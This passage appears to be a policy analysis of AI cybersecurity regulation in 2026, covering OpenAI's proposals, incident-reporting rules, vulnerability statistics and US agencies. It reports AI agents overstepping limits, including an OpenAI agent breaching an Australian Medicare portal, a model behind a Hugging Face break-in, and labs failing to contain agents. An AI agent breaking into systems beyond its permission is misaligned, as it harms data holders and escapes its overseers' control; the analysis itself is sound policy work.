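Some states already require much of what OpenAI wants from developers. Its June framework took its minimum requirements from state laws, which had borrowed from the companies' own practices. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A federal version would still be worth having because it would bind developers in every state and a company could not quietly abandon it, though it would require little that OpenAI does not already do.

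OpenAI asks for stricter rules on models that misbehave than the laws in force impose. Its September list, published by Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, includes mandatory monitoring for misalignment, alignment tests before deployment, and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. SB 53 requires nothing comparable for each run. The proposed duty would start well before release, so it would cover models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

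The October blueprint also covers more kinds of organization than any of the other rules in the table. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act is a general security law for every startup that builds on another company's model. This broader coverage is probably the blueprint's largest addition, but it is also the part the opening pages describe in the least detail.

OpenAI's June framework asks for less outside control than the November framework. It relied on periodic inspections by outside firms and a federal center that could not block a release. The November framework would put government examiners on site while a company is still training its models. An examiner at OpenAI on 27 June could have asked why the test was still running after an alert, while an annual inspector would probably have read about it later in the company's own report.

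OpenAI's own arrangements depend on people inside the organization. A safety advisory group can review decisions to move a model to the next stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises the process. Outsiders have to trust that these bodies are strict, and the company has a commercial incentive to move on to the next stage.

The proposals also differ on how mature the science is. The November framework treats AI as a dangerous technology like nuclear material, for which governments can define levels and matching safeguards. OpenAI calls rigorous safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks) an aspiration, and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised the same problem about OpenAI's June requirements, arguing that the most important ones rely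 on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet, and that OpenAI's framework sums up years of work in single sentences.

This criticism applies even more to hazard levels due in six months. It applies less to the plain security duties, because companies can keep a training cluster off the internet, keep logs and notify the victim after a break-in without any new science.

### The Medicare portal

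In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The case is a useful test of reporting rules because lawmakers wrote most of them for much bigger disasters.

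| Rule | Deadline | Who gets the report | Would it cover the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as signed in 2025 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably not |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | A New York state office | Not in effect, and probably not |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office | Doubtful, given the minor effects and the location |
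| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | An under secretary | Possibly, but not in effect |
| OpenAI's June framework | None | Not named | Only if the agent ran on a deployed model |
| OpenAI's September list | "Prompt" | Not named in Stanciuc's account | Probably |

California's definition of a critical safety incident is the main obstacle there. It covers cases such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. An agent that gets into a health data portal and does little damage would probably meet neither description. The FRONTIER Act would be more likely to cover it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm, and that the reporting deadline is 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier draft.

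None of these rules clearly requires a developer to notify an organization that the developer's agent has broken into. Officials in Sacramento or Washington could have had a report for weeks while their counterparts in Canberra knew nothing. Ordinary data-breach laws don't fill this gap well either, because they generally require the organization that held the data to report the breach, and it can't do that if it hasn't noticed the intrusion.

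The deadlines also matter less than they seem to, because they run from the day the company discovers the incident. If the agent got in on 15 June and OpenAI's monitors had caught it that day, a report under a 72-hour rule would have been due by 18 June. If OpenAI had instead found the breach on 1 September while searching old records, the report would have been due by 4 September, 81 days after the breach. Catching the agent on the first day would have brought the report forward by 78 days, compared with 12 days from cutting the California deadline from 15 days to three.

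A reporting duty alone would also reward companies that don't search, since the reporting deadline never starts for a developer that never looks through its records. Lawmakers would therefore need to combine it with a duty to monitor, as OpenAI did in its September list.

OpenAI has since made its own disclosure policy more open. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported on 16 September, in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, that the company was introducing a process for employees to report safety problems internally. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and OpenAI investigates safeguard failures whether or not they caused harm. But it discloses them only when it considers this possible and appropriate, and its safety advisory group settles disagreements. A future victim in Australia would therefore still depend on OpenAI's judgment about what to disclose.

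A rule that fits the Medicare case would require the developer to notify the affected organization within a few days of discovering a breach, even if the damage was small. This would produce many notices about minor incidents, such as agents posting junk on public websites. A sensible rule would let companies report those in batches but still require prompt notice of serious breaches, such as a break-in at a government health portal.

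The blueprint's duty to secure systems might not have covered the portal. The portal's operator neither developed nor hosted the agent, and it could have become a target without using AI. Any organization with a website can be in the same position, so the duty on "users" of AI leaves out some of the people agents are most likely to harm.

### Small companies and fixed costs

Large companies can bear security duties more easily than small ones, so a large company that asks for them invites suspicion. Stanciuc makes this point about OpenAI's September list, remarking that a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind. A rule that costs OpenAI a little and a rival a lot would benefit OpenAI even if it did nothing for security.

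Some of the costs scale with a company's size. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If the same rate applied to every company, a startup with a $100,000 computing bill would pay another $20,000, and a lab with a $10 billion bill would pay another $2 billion. The startup might struggle to afford this, but it would not be at a special disadvantage.

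Other costs are about the same whatever a company's size. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes at least five people working 40 hours each. At $200,000 per person, that comes to $1 million a year. OpenAI could easily afford this, but a startup with 12 employees would have to assign almost half of them to the watch or pay another company to do it.

The laws and bills for developers mainly use thresholds to avoid burdening smaller companies. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act requires continuous outside assessment only of the largest developers. OpenAI also wrote in June that a federal framework should avoid unnecessary barriers for startups. As long as the duties apply only to frontier developers, the objection that they cost too much is fairly weak, because almost any company that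 can afford to train a frontier model can also afford five guards.

The case for a threshold for security duties becomes much stronger once the duties extend to deployers and users, as OpenAI proposed in October, because most of those organizations are small. The blueprint's opening pages contain no such threshold. Revenue would be a poor basis for one, because a three-person company may have an agent with access to the records of four hospitals. It would make more sense to base the duties on what an agent can access or change. A startup whose assistant can see only free appointment slots would need a log and an off switch. If the assistant could also change prescriptions, the startup would need someone to monitor it, whatever the company's revenue.

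Templates can make paperwork easier. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) is a sample policy for frontier developers that anyone may copy for free. It draws mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. METR says it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels. A similar template for deployers would be useful, with the same warning. A startup could copy a policy in an afternoon without making its software any safer, and an enforcer who checked only the document would not notice.

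If the law required outside audits before there were enough qualified auditors, small companies would be hurt most, because the big labs could hire the few available and everyone else would have to wait. Lawmakers could avoid this by starting with duties companies can carry out themselves, then adding audits for smaller firms once there are enough auditors.

### Models on private machines

Duties on hosts don't cover a thief who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on his own computers, because no inference provider can monitor him or close his account. On paper, he might have a user's duty to secure the systems he controls. He may comply, since he has good reasons to keep the police and other thieves out, but that wouldn't stop him from misusing the model.

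Duties on a model's developer help only before the developer releases the weights. If the developer is in China, American lawmakers may be unable to enforce even those duties.

Duties on hosts could still be useful. Powerful open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many users will rent a service instead of buying chips. A host that checks its customers and cooperates with investigators would hinder criminals who can't afford a private server, though the most capable groups would run their own machines anyway. The rules would have to apply to all hosts in a market, or criminals would move to whichever host checks least.

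A badly written duty could burden defenders more than attackers. Some defenders host their own models, as Hugging Face did in July, and they might fall under OpenAI's definition of an inference provider, a service that hosts and runs models. A hospital that runs a model only for its own security team doesn't look much like a service, but a cautious lawyer might worry that a hospital group running one for its 12 members does. If the group had to meet the same requirements as a large cloud company, it might drop the plan, while attackers carried on as before. An exemption for organizations that host models only for their own defense would avoid this.

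Only the duty on the organizations under attack still works when the thief runs his own model. A hospital that has fixed the missing check on its test-results page is safe from that attack whether the thief uses OpenAI's best model, a Chinese model running in a warehouse, or a script he wrote himself. But a legal duty alone would not give the hospital the staff, money or downtime it needs to install patches.

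## Finding software flaws and getting them fixed

OpenAI's October blueprint asks governments to help modernize cyber defenses and encourage investment in that work. OpenAI says insecure software, weak access controls, and underfunded maintenance and recovery are decades-old problems. A small hospital could easily have them all: a test-results page that lacks a security check, a former nurse's account that still opens patient records, and backups that nobody has tried to restore since the technician who set them up retired.

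AI helps with some of these problems much more than others. An agent might find the missing check in minutes and list every account that nobody has used for a year, but it can't buy a second server or decide that the hospital will do without its records system for a night. AI has greatly increased the number of flaws people find, and the figures from 2026 suggest that repairs have not kept up.

### From discovery to installation

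The table follows one flaw in software that a company sells to many hospitals.

| Step | What AI speeds up | What still waits for people |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery: someone notices the flaw | Reading the code and trying out attacks | Permission to test, and access to the code |
| Validation: someone shows that it is real | Building a test copy and running an exploit on it | Judging how much harm it could do |
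| Reporting: the finder tells the maker | Drafting the report and merging duplicates | Someone at the maker reading and accepting it |
| Patching: the maker changes the software | Writing and testing the change | Approving changes that could affect patients |
| Installation: each hospital updates its copy | Checking which machines still lack the patch | Downtime, money and a person to take responsibility |

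People who find a software flaw normally report it privately and give the maker time to write a patch, because publishing it immediately would also help attackers. The maker may be a large company with a security team or a volunteer who maintains open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers may receive large numbers of reports they didn't ask for.

Checking that a reported flaw is real saves the software maker's time, and AI has made this more necessary. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, reviews exploits posted online. According to *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026), the company had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August, 87% of its total for all of 2025. Fake AI-written exploits are now common for high-profile flaws, though VulnCheck most often rejects posts because they contain no exploit code.

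Patch installation was getting slower even before most of this year's surge. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports from Verizon's annual study of data breaches that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. Ament and colleagues needed less than two days to turn a published Firefox fix into a working attack. Firefox usually updates itself, so most of its users don't wait 43 days for a fix, but a lot of hospital software can't update itself.

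In June, OpenAI shifted Daybreak's emphasis from finding flaws to automating patches. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery*, the company argued that models now find flaws faster than defenders can deal with them.

### Counting flaws and attacks

Most publicly known vulnerabilities get a number in the CVE list, an international catalog. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 as of 13 November. CVE.ICU, a website that tracks the catalog, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Both counts were more than double the 2025 total, with almost seven weeks of the year left.

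An entry records that somebody found and published a flaw, which may have been in the code for a decade. The increase therefore doesn't mean that software became twice as bad in a year.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the growth. He is probably right, but this is more a judgment than a count. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) attributes only 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery, while the catalog was growing by more than 5,000 a month. Finders don't have to name their tools, so the true number could be much higher.

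The widely quoted figure that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws also comes from VulnCheck. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found the first evidence of real attacks on 495 vulnerabilities, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period (*The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026). The ratio was 1.9% a year earlier.

The 495 probably include many older flaws. VulnCheck (2026) reported adding 884 vulnerabilities to its list of exploited ones in 2025, but attackers had used only about 1% of that year's new flaws, or roughly 480, by the end of December. Most of the other 400 or so must have come from earlier years. So the 1.4% compares this year's newly attacked flaws with this year's newly published ones. It doesn't mean the other 98.6% are harmless, because attackers may use some of them next year.

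Cornelißen reports that attackers were still using about 1.4% of flaws in November. If that percentage stays the same while the total number of flaws doubles, attackers are using twice as many. 1.4% of 48,150 flaws is 674, while 1.4% of 100,222 is 1,403.

A steady ratio would also mean that attackers began exploiting new flaws much faster later in the year. The first-half figure works out to about 80 newly exploited flaws a month. To reach 1,403 by 13 November, attackers would have had to start exploiting about 900 more in four and a half months, or 200 a month. But VulnCheck may have repeated its first-half percentage in November, so this calculated increase still needs to be checked against an actual count.

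Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026). Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in those eight months, more than the 127 in all of 2025. At that rate, the total for the year would be about 210, an increase of two-thirds. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) puts the growth in exploitation at almost 100%, presumably compared with the same months of 2025.

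Google's count of 141 is about 0.25% of the flaws disclosed in that time. VulnCheck's ratio is several times higher, probably because it includes older flaws and collects reports of attacks from more sources. Percentages should therefore be quoted with their source.

The evidence that AI makes attacks easier is weaker than the evidence that it makes flaws easier to find. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 AI-found flaws in VulnCheck's count, about the same rate as for other flaws. A VulnCheck researcher said in July that AI was so far helping research more than exploitation (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). But VulnCheck's count covers only how defenders or researchers found the flaws, not whether attackers used AI to exploit them. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and published exploits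 than to look for new flaws, which would make delays in installing patches more dangerous.

A hospital can use these numbers to decide what to fix first. If 5,000 of this year's flaws affect software it runs and attackers use 1.4% of them, that makes 70, or a bit more than one a week, which even a small team can manage. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, similarly recommends looking at evidence of exploitation, exposed systems and the effect on the business, since a severity score alone isn't enough. But a flaw gets onto a list of exploited vulnerabilities only after someone has attacked it, so relying on the list doesn't protect the first victims.

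### Many reports and few recorded fixes

Some large companies can repair flaws at the new pace. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. Microsoft combines most Windows fixes into large updates, so a hospital doesn't have to install 1,400 separate patches. But if one fix breaks the appointment software, the hospital can't easily leave it out and keep the others.

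Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners an advanced model for defensive work, has led to far fewer completed repairs. By July, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings, but VulnCheck could trace only 126 published CVEs to them and found evidence of attacks on one of those CVEs. By 9 November, VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs, less than half a percent of the year's total.

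VulnCheck then examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws its AI had found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that Anthropic had marked as fixed and 4,866 more that it had reported to maintainers. The fixes made up about 4% of the total.

This result is poor, but it may improve. Some of the reports may have been recent, and a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest, since it sells information companies use to choose which flaws to patch. A better test would follow all the flaws reported in one month and record how many had a patch after 30, 90 and 180 days.

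Even so, the ledger gives some idea of the burden on maintainers. If each of the 4,866 reports took half a working day to read, check and fix, together they would take about 2,400 working days, or 11 years for one person. The work is spread over many projects, but a volunteer who gets 40 of the reports would still have a month of unpaid work.

AI companies could reduce this burden by sending a tested patch with each report. OpenAI reported in June that it had used its models to write patches for critical flaws in the Linux kernel, FreeBSD and other operating systems, as well as in widely used browsers and networking software. Maintainers would still have to understand each patch before accepting it, because a hurried change to software that millions of people use can do more damage than the flaw.

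### Inside the Defense Factory

OpenAI is trying to repair flaws in its own systems faster with the Defense Factory, which runs agents continuously through every step from finding a flaw to installing the fix. According to OpenAI's *The Defense Factory*, the agents first build an inventory of the company's systems and the teams responsible for them. They search the code for flaws and add what they find to the reports OpenAI already has. They then try to reproduce each suspected flaw in a copy of the system that OpenAI deletes after the run.

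If the attack works, agents report the flaw to the team that probably owns the system. They also write a patch and test whether it removes the flaw without breaking normal functions. People review consequential changes, and OpenAI wants an independent test of each fix once the fix is deployed. Agents record what they learn so that the next run can use it.

OpenAI reports that in its first security sprint, which covered more than 100 service areas, agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% of findings in running software. After this reproduction test, the false-positive rate was 0.81%. Teams accepted 90.6% of the flaws agents assigned to them, and OpenAI rolled back 0.53% of fixes.

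Suppose these rates applied one after another to 1,000 findings:

- Removing duplicates would leave 630.
- Agents would reproduce about 123 of these, and about one of the 123 would be a false alarm.
- Teams would accept about 111 as their own, and the other 12 would need someone to find the right owner.
- OpenAI would roll back fewer than one of the fixes.

OpenAI doesn't explain whether the percentages all refer to the same findings, so the real numbers may be different. But if they are close, engineers would receive about an eighth of the original findings, with proof that nearly all of them were real. That would help a maintainer with hundreds of unread reports a lot.

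An agent's failure to reproduce a flaw doesn't prove that the flaw is absent, so some of the remaining 507 findings could be real flaws that the test copy was too crude to reveal. OpenAI had trouble with missing software and configuration differences, and had to learn to distinguish flaws that did not reproduce from tests that could not run.

OpenAI also leaves out the most important measurement, the time from discovery to a working fix. It built the Defense Factory to shorten that time, but gives no figure for it before or after the change. The October edition of OpenAI's page charts urgent and high-priority issues that staff marked as completed over five weeks, but OpenAI notes that this doesn't mean anyone had independently verified the deployed fixes. That is a serious gap, because OpenAI had already found that some patches in its code had not reached all its machines.

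On 2 November OpenAI announced that it was preparing a second sprint with Cathedral, an outside security firm whose researchers will use OpenAI's models to test the company's defenses. If Cathedral rechecks the flaws from the first sprint and OpenAI publishes the results, outsiders will be able to see how many repairs worked.

### Brockman's advice

In his August post, Brockman turned OpenAI's approach into ten steps for other organizations. He tells them to get support from management, rehearse an attack, and give the security team an agent straight away, without waiting for the rest of the company. He says the agent should begin with logins, sensitive data and internet-facing systems.

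The agent should then work through the organization's backlog of known flaws, pick out the exploitable ones, look for similar mistakes elsewhere and recommend what to fix first. Brockman wants it to write a patch for each confirmed flaw and a test that would catch the mistake if it came back. He would keep people in charge of consequential changes. He also recommends giving agents read-only access at first and letting them do more as they prove reliable, which is sensible given how OpenAI's own agents behaved in July.

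Brockman recognizes that more findings can make matters worse, so he calls producing findings that people have to check an "anti-goal" for OpenAI's own security work. In the longer term, he hopes to prevent many flaws by training models to write more secure code and to prove mathematically that software has certain security properties.

The advice suits companies that write their own software. A hospital buys most of its software, so it can't review changes before the vendor ships them and often can't write a patch. It could still use an agent to find unused accounts and exposed servers, sort its backlog and prepare evidence for the vendor. Brockman also suggests applying for Trusted Access for Cyber before an incident.

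He gives no results from organizations that followed the ten steps. His evidence comes from his own website and from OpenAI, and neither is much like a hospital, where a failed change could delay treatment.

### When a patch causes an outage

Organizations delay patches partly because patches sometimes break things. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration drew attention to this risk. The network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years.

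There is little evidence that AI caused the outages. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its failure. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to fix flaws that AI had found, but no official blamed hurried patching for the other four. Those four show, at most, how much depends on a few large systems.

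OpenAI's rollback rate of 0.53% gives a rough idea of the risk. At that rate, an organization that installs 200 fixes a year would expect to undo about one. A small hospital would probably have to undo a larger share, because OpenAI tests patches on copies of its own systems and the hospital may have no copies to test on. Rolling back a change to a website is a nuisance, but an error in a medication system could hurt someone.

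A hospital can reduce the danger of a faulty patch by installing it on a few machines first and waiting to see whether they still work. How long it should wait depends on how easily an attacker can reach the system. Two weeks is reasonable for a scanner with no internet connection, but too long for a web browser if attackers can turn a published fix into an attack in two days. If a patch for an exposed server looks risky, the hospital may be able to block outside access to the server while it tests the patch.

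### Paying for basic protections first

Critics of the August open letter think governments should pay for ordinary security before buying AI. The same argument applies to the October blueprint, which also calls for public help and investment. In CPO Magazine, Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security company Xcape, described the letter as "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution". If the signatories believe AI has created a new danger for everyone, he argued, they should spend heavily on defense themselves. He also wants each system to have someone responsible for its security, which costs little but is often missing.

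John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, asked why companies that earn billions from security don't give free threat information to everyone and free services to towns that can't afford them. Jake Williams of IANS Research pointed to a conflict of interest. Several AI labs behind the letter had recently failed to contain their own agents, and he suspected them of wanting people to believe, wrongly in his view, that AI-powered break-ins are inevitable.

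OpenAI's $1 billion support program from September partly addresses Strand's complaint, but not McFarlane's, because a hospital can't use it to buy a backup server.

Verizon's breach data also support the critics. In 31% of the breaches in its 2026 study, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability, which was the most common method. That is a good reason to patch faster, but an organization that patched everything instantly would still face the methods behind the other 69%, such as stolen passwords. A second check at login helps against those, separate networks limit the damage however the attacker got in, and good backups help the hospital recover from an unforeseen attack.

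Still, basic protections and AI tools compete less than the critics suggest. An agent can find the forgotten accounts and exposed controllers that McFarlane worries about, and many of the repairs depend more on staff time than on equipment. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that organizations find and patch their vulnerabilities before setting up AI-enabled defenses to watch for new ones, which is a reasonable order for most.

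What to fund first also depends on the organization. A software maker can fix one flaw for thousands of customers, so better AI for finding and patching flaws could be a very good investment for it. A water utility with one technician should probably pay first for someone to take its controllers off the internet and test its backups.

### Legal duties on software makers

Insecure software is the first long-standing problem OpenAI names, but the legal duty it proposes for companies that build, host and use AI would do little to fix it. The company that sold the hospital its test-results software might not use AI, and it doesn't control the copy on the hospital's server.

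The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is aimed at such companies. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. The dates below are the ones the EU set when it adopted its two laws in 2024.

| Rule | Who it binds | Main duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | Makers of software and connected devices | Warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
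| EU Cyber Resilience Act: security and updates | The same makers | Sell products without known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years | Applies from 11 December 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | Compensate people for injury and some other damage from defects, including missing security updates | Covers products sold from 9 December 2026 |
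| UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act | Makers of connected consumer devices | Avoid shared default passwords, accept reports of flaws, and state how long updates will last | Applies since April 2024 |
| US rules on medical devices | Makers of connected devices that need federal approval | Plan how to find and fix flaws, and list the software components | Applies since March 2023 |

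The part of the Cyber Resilience Act that applies today requires makers to report a flaw only once attackers are using it, so it covers very few of the flaws AI finds. If attackers used 1.3% of the 4,866 unfixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger, makers would have to report about 63. They could leave the other 4,800 unfixed for another year without breaking that rule.

From December 2027 the Act will require makers to fix vulnerabilities without delay and to provide most security updates for free. Fines for breaking the main security requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company that finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product will have to tell the maintainer and share the code for any fix it writes. The Act largely exempts volunteers who publish software non-commercially. This seems right, since a fine would be more likely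 to make a volunteer quit than work faster.

The Act would probably cover the hospital's test-results page if the hospital bought the software and runs it on its own server, but probably not if a local developer built the page as an ordinary website, because the Act is mainly about products. Medical devices have separate EU rules.

The United States has no comparable federal law for software in general. The device rules cover a networked infusion pump, for example, but not a hospital's booking system. American hospitals may still benefit from the European law, because a company that has to write a patch for European customers has little reason to withhold it from American ones.

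## Public agencies and essential services

A water utility with one technician can't watch for attackers around the clock or study every new vulnerability. It relies on public bodies for warnings, advice and help after a break-in, and OpenAI wants governments to strengthen those bodies. OpenAI's October announcement mentions "more resilient public institutions", but the blueprint's opening pages don't specify which agencies should get more money, staff or legal powers. The only tasks those pages describe for public institutions are testing frontier models before release and supporting independent assessments.

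OpenAI was more specific in other documents this year.

| Body | Role OpenAI proposed | Money and staff | New powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Support programs that bring AI tools to small organizations (April) | No figures | None |
| CAISI | Test the most capable models before release (June) | Permanent funding and faster hiring, without figures | Compulsory testing, but no power to block a release |
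| MS-ISAC | Train state and local defenders to use OpenAI's models (September) | Subsidized access and technical help from OpenAI | None |

Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, wrote in the April plan that resilience would require both democratic institutions and wider access to technology. OpenAI has since committed $1 billion to access and left Congress to fund the institutions. This division is reasonable because a company shouldn't pay for the agency that tests its models, but it makes the blueprint depend on agencies that Congress and the White House have recently been cutting.

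### CISA after the cuts

CISA warns organizations about attacks, scans their internet-facing systems if they ask, and sends advisers to utilities, hospitals and local governments. It can order civilian federal agencies to install a patch, but it can't order a private hospital or a town's water utility to do so.

CISA had about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 and about 2,400 by the end of the year. The Trump administration's budget request for fiscal year 2026 would have cut its funding by about $495 million, roughly a sixth. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so if all 2,400 employees worked on nothing else, each would be responsible for about 21. CISA also has to help hospitals, power companies, banks and organizations in a dozen other sectors.

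The Hugging Face incident changed some minds in Congress. Raw Story's *GOP rushes to save election security agency gutted by Trump* (2026), a second-hand account from a left-leaning site, described Republicans in late July as moving to restore the money and staff they had voted to cut from CISA. The agency was still rebuilding on 26 October, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (2026).

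CISA published its strategy, "CISA 2030", days after OpenAI released its blueprint. The strategy has three pillars, "defend, harden, prevail", and includes a review of whether CISA's existing capabilities are good enough for them, according to Starks (2026), in *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*. The schedule for the review and progress reports runs for a year, which is normal for a government agency, but open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones in two to seven months. By the time CISA finishes its review, attackers may be able to download models as good at hacking as the ones OpenAI now reserves for vetted defenders.

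CISA's new strategic plan mentions AI only briefly, as Geller (2026) noted in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*. Most of what CISA can do for a utility (finding exposed equipment, sharing warnings, rehearsing an outage) was useful before AI and still is, so the brief mention is little cause for alarm. The plan also gives special attention to suppliers, and CISA promises guidance on the risks of depending on other companies' products, which a hospital that buys nearly all its software needs. But the brief mention of AI suggests that CISA doesn't plan to lead the expansion of AI-based defense that OpenAI envisions.

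In November CISA gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks, the country's preparedness and the agency's ability to respond. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*, reports that the guidance uses terms familiar from military and intelligence planning. Faster reporting to senior officials requires few resources and is worth having. OpenAI's July incident got worse partly because the leaders who handled an outage didn't know what another team had seen in May. But better internal reporting won't give CISA more advisers to send to utilities.

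The White House has also turned to other agencies for AI security. In October it unveiled a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). That same week, Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found CISA "nowhere to be seen" in the government's newest AI security project, apparently the same task force. Intelligence agencies may well be the first to learn that a foreign group has a new AI attack tool, but they are poorly placed to warn thousands of town utilities, because much of what they know is secret and few utilities have staff with security clearances. CISA was set up partly to pass on such warnings.

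### What CAISI could test

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its current name in June 2025. It is part of the Commerce Department and tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI wants it to become the government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety".

The institute's budget has been small. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, while Britain had started its own frontier AI team, which became AISI, with £100 million. Still, testing models before release may not require a huge organization. Suppose five developers each release four important models a year, and each model takes six people six weeks to test. That comes to 720 person-weeks, or about 16 full-time employees, who would cost $3.2 million at $200,000 each. Running the models can also be fairly cheap. At AISI's cost of about $85 for a full attempt at its simulated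 network attack, 1,000 attempts would cost $85,000.

Hiring is probably the harder problem, because people who can do this work can earn far more at the companies whose models they would test. The faster hiring OpenAI requested in June would reduce the delay but not the pay gap. The work would also grow quickly if CAISI had to monitor models during training, which it would need to do to catch a model like the internal prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

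Johnson reported that Senators Cantwell and Rounds want federal agencies to test models more rigorously, including for the ability to escape test environments, and want independent testing as well. Independent testers could do some of CAISI's work, but someone would have to make sure that different organizations' results were comparable, and CAISI would be the obvious choice.

### MS-ISAC and its pilot

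MS-ISAC is closer to the organizations that need help. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, runs it for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. MS-ISAC provides threat intelligence and real-time warnings, and helps members respond to attacks. Its members include utilities, public hospitals, schools and police forces. If attackers break into one county's payroll system, MS-ISAC can tell the other members what to look for before the same group attacks them.

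For years the federal government paid for much of MS-ISAC's work, and most members got its services free. In 2025 CISA cut the funding, then let the agreement behind it expire at the end of September. The Center for Internet Security began charging for membership the next month. Fees are a particular problem because the members least able to pay are often the ones with no other source of warnings. When a member leaves, MS-ISAC also stops hearing about attacks on that member, which makes its warnings a little worse for everyone else.

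In September OpenAI and the Center for Internet Security announced a pilot to train cyber defenders at public bodies. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would last six months. An initial group of water utilities and other public bodies will get access to Daybreak, guided training and hands-on help. OpenAI wants them to learn how to check and rank findings and coordinate repairs, and to develop a method that other members could use later. The Center for Internet Security expects the pilot to show how AI can help organizations "focus on the risks that matter most".

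The design is sensible, because small organizations usually find it harder to prioritize and fix flaws than to find them. Neither partner has announced how many organizations will take part or what result would count as success. The most useful figure would be the number of serious flaws participants had fixed by the end. The number of participants still using the tools six months after free access stops would also be useful.

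The pilot would also give MS-ISAC new responsibilities. TechInformed pointed out in the spring that reaching small organizations through intermediaries shifts some of the risk of oversight onto them. If someone steals a participating utility's account, OpenAI's monitors may notice first, but the utility will probably call MS-ISAC for help. MS-ISAC has just lost its federal funding and will need money for that work.

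### What a water utility needs besides a model

Attackers hit several US water systems in 2026. Cyber Daily reported that the attacks caused disruption and have been tentatively attributed to Iranian hackers. OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use of its models, Daybreak access and technical help. Some used the offer to review code and settings, confirm flaws, and write and check patches while keeping the water running.

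OpenAI's announcement leaves out how many utilities accepted, how much of the $1 million they used and how the attackers got in. How they got in matters most for judging the help, because a code review does little against an attacker who guessed a password. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and workers switched to running the equipment by hand. Similar controllers hit in that campaign were on the public internet, and many still had the manufacturer's default password, 1111.

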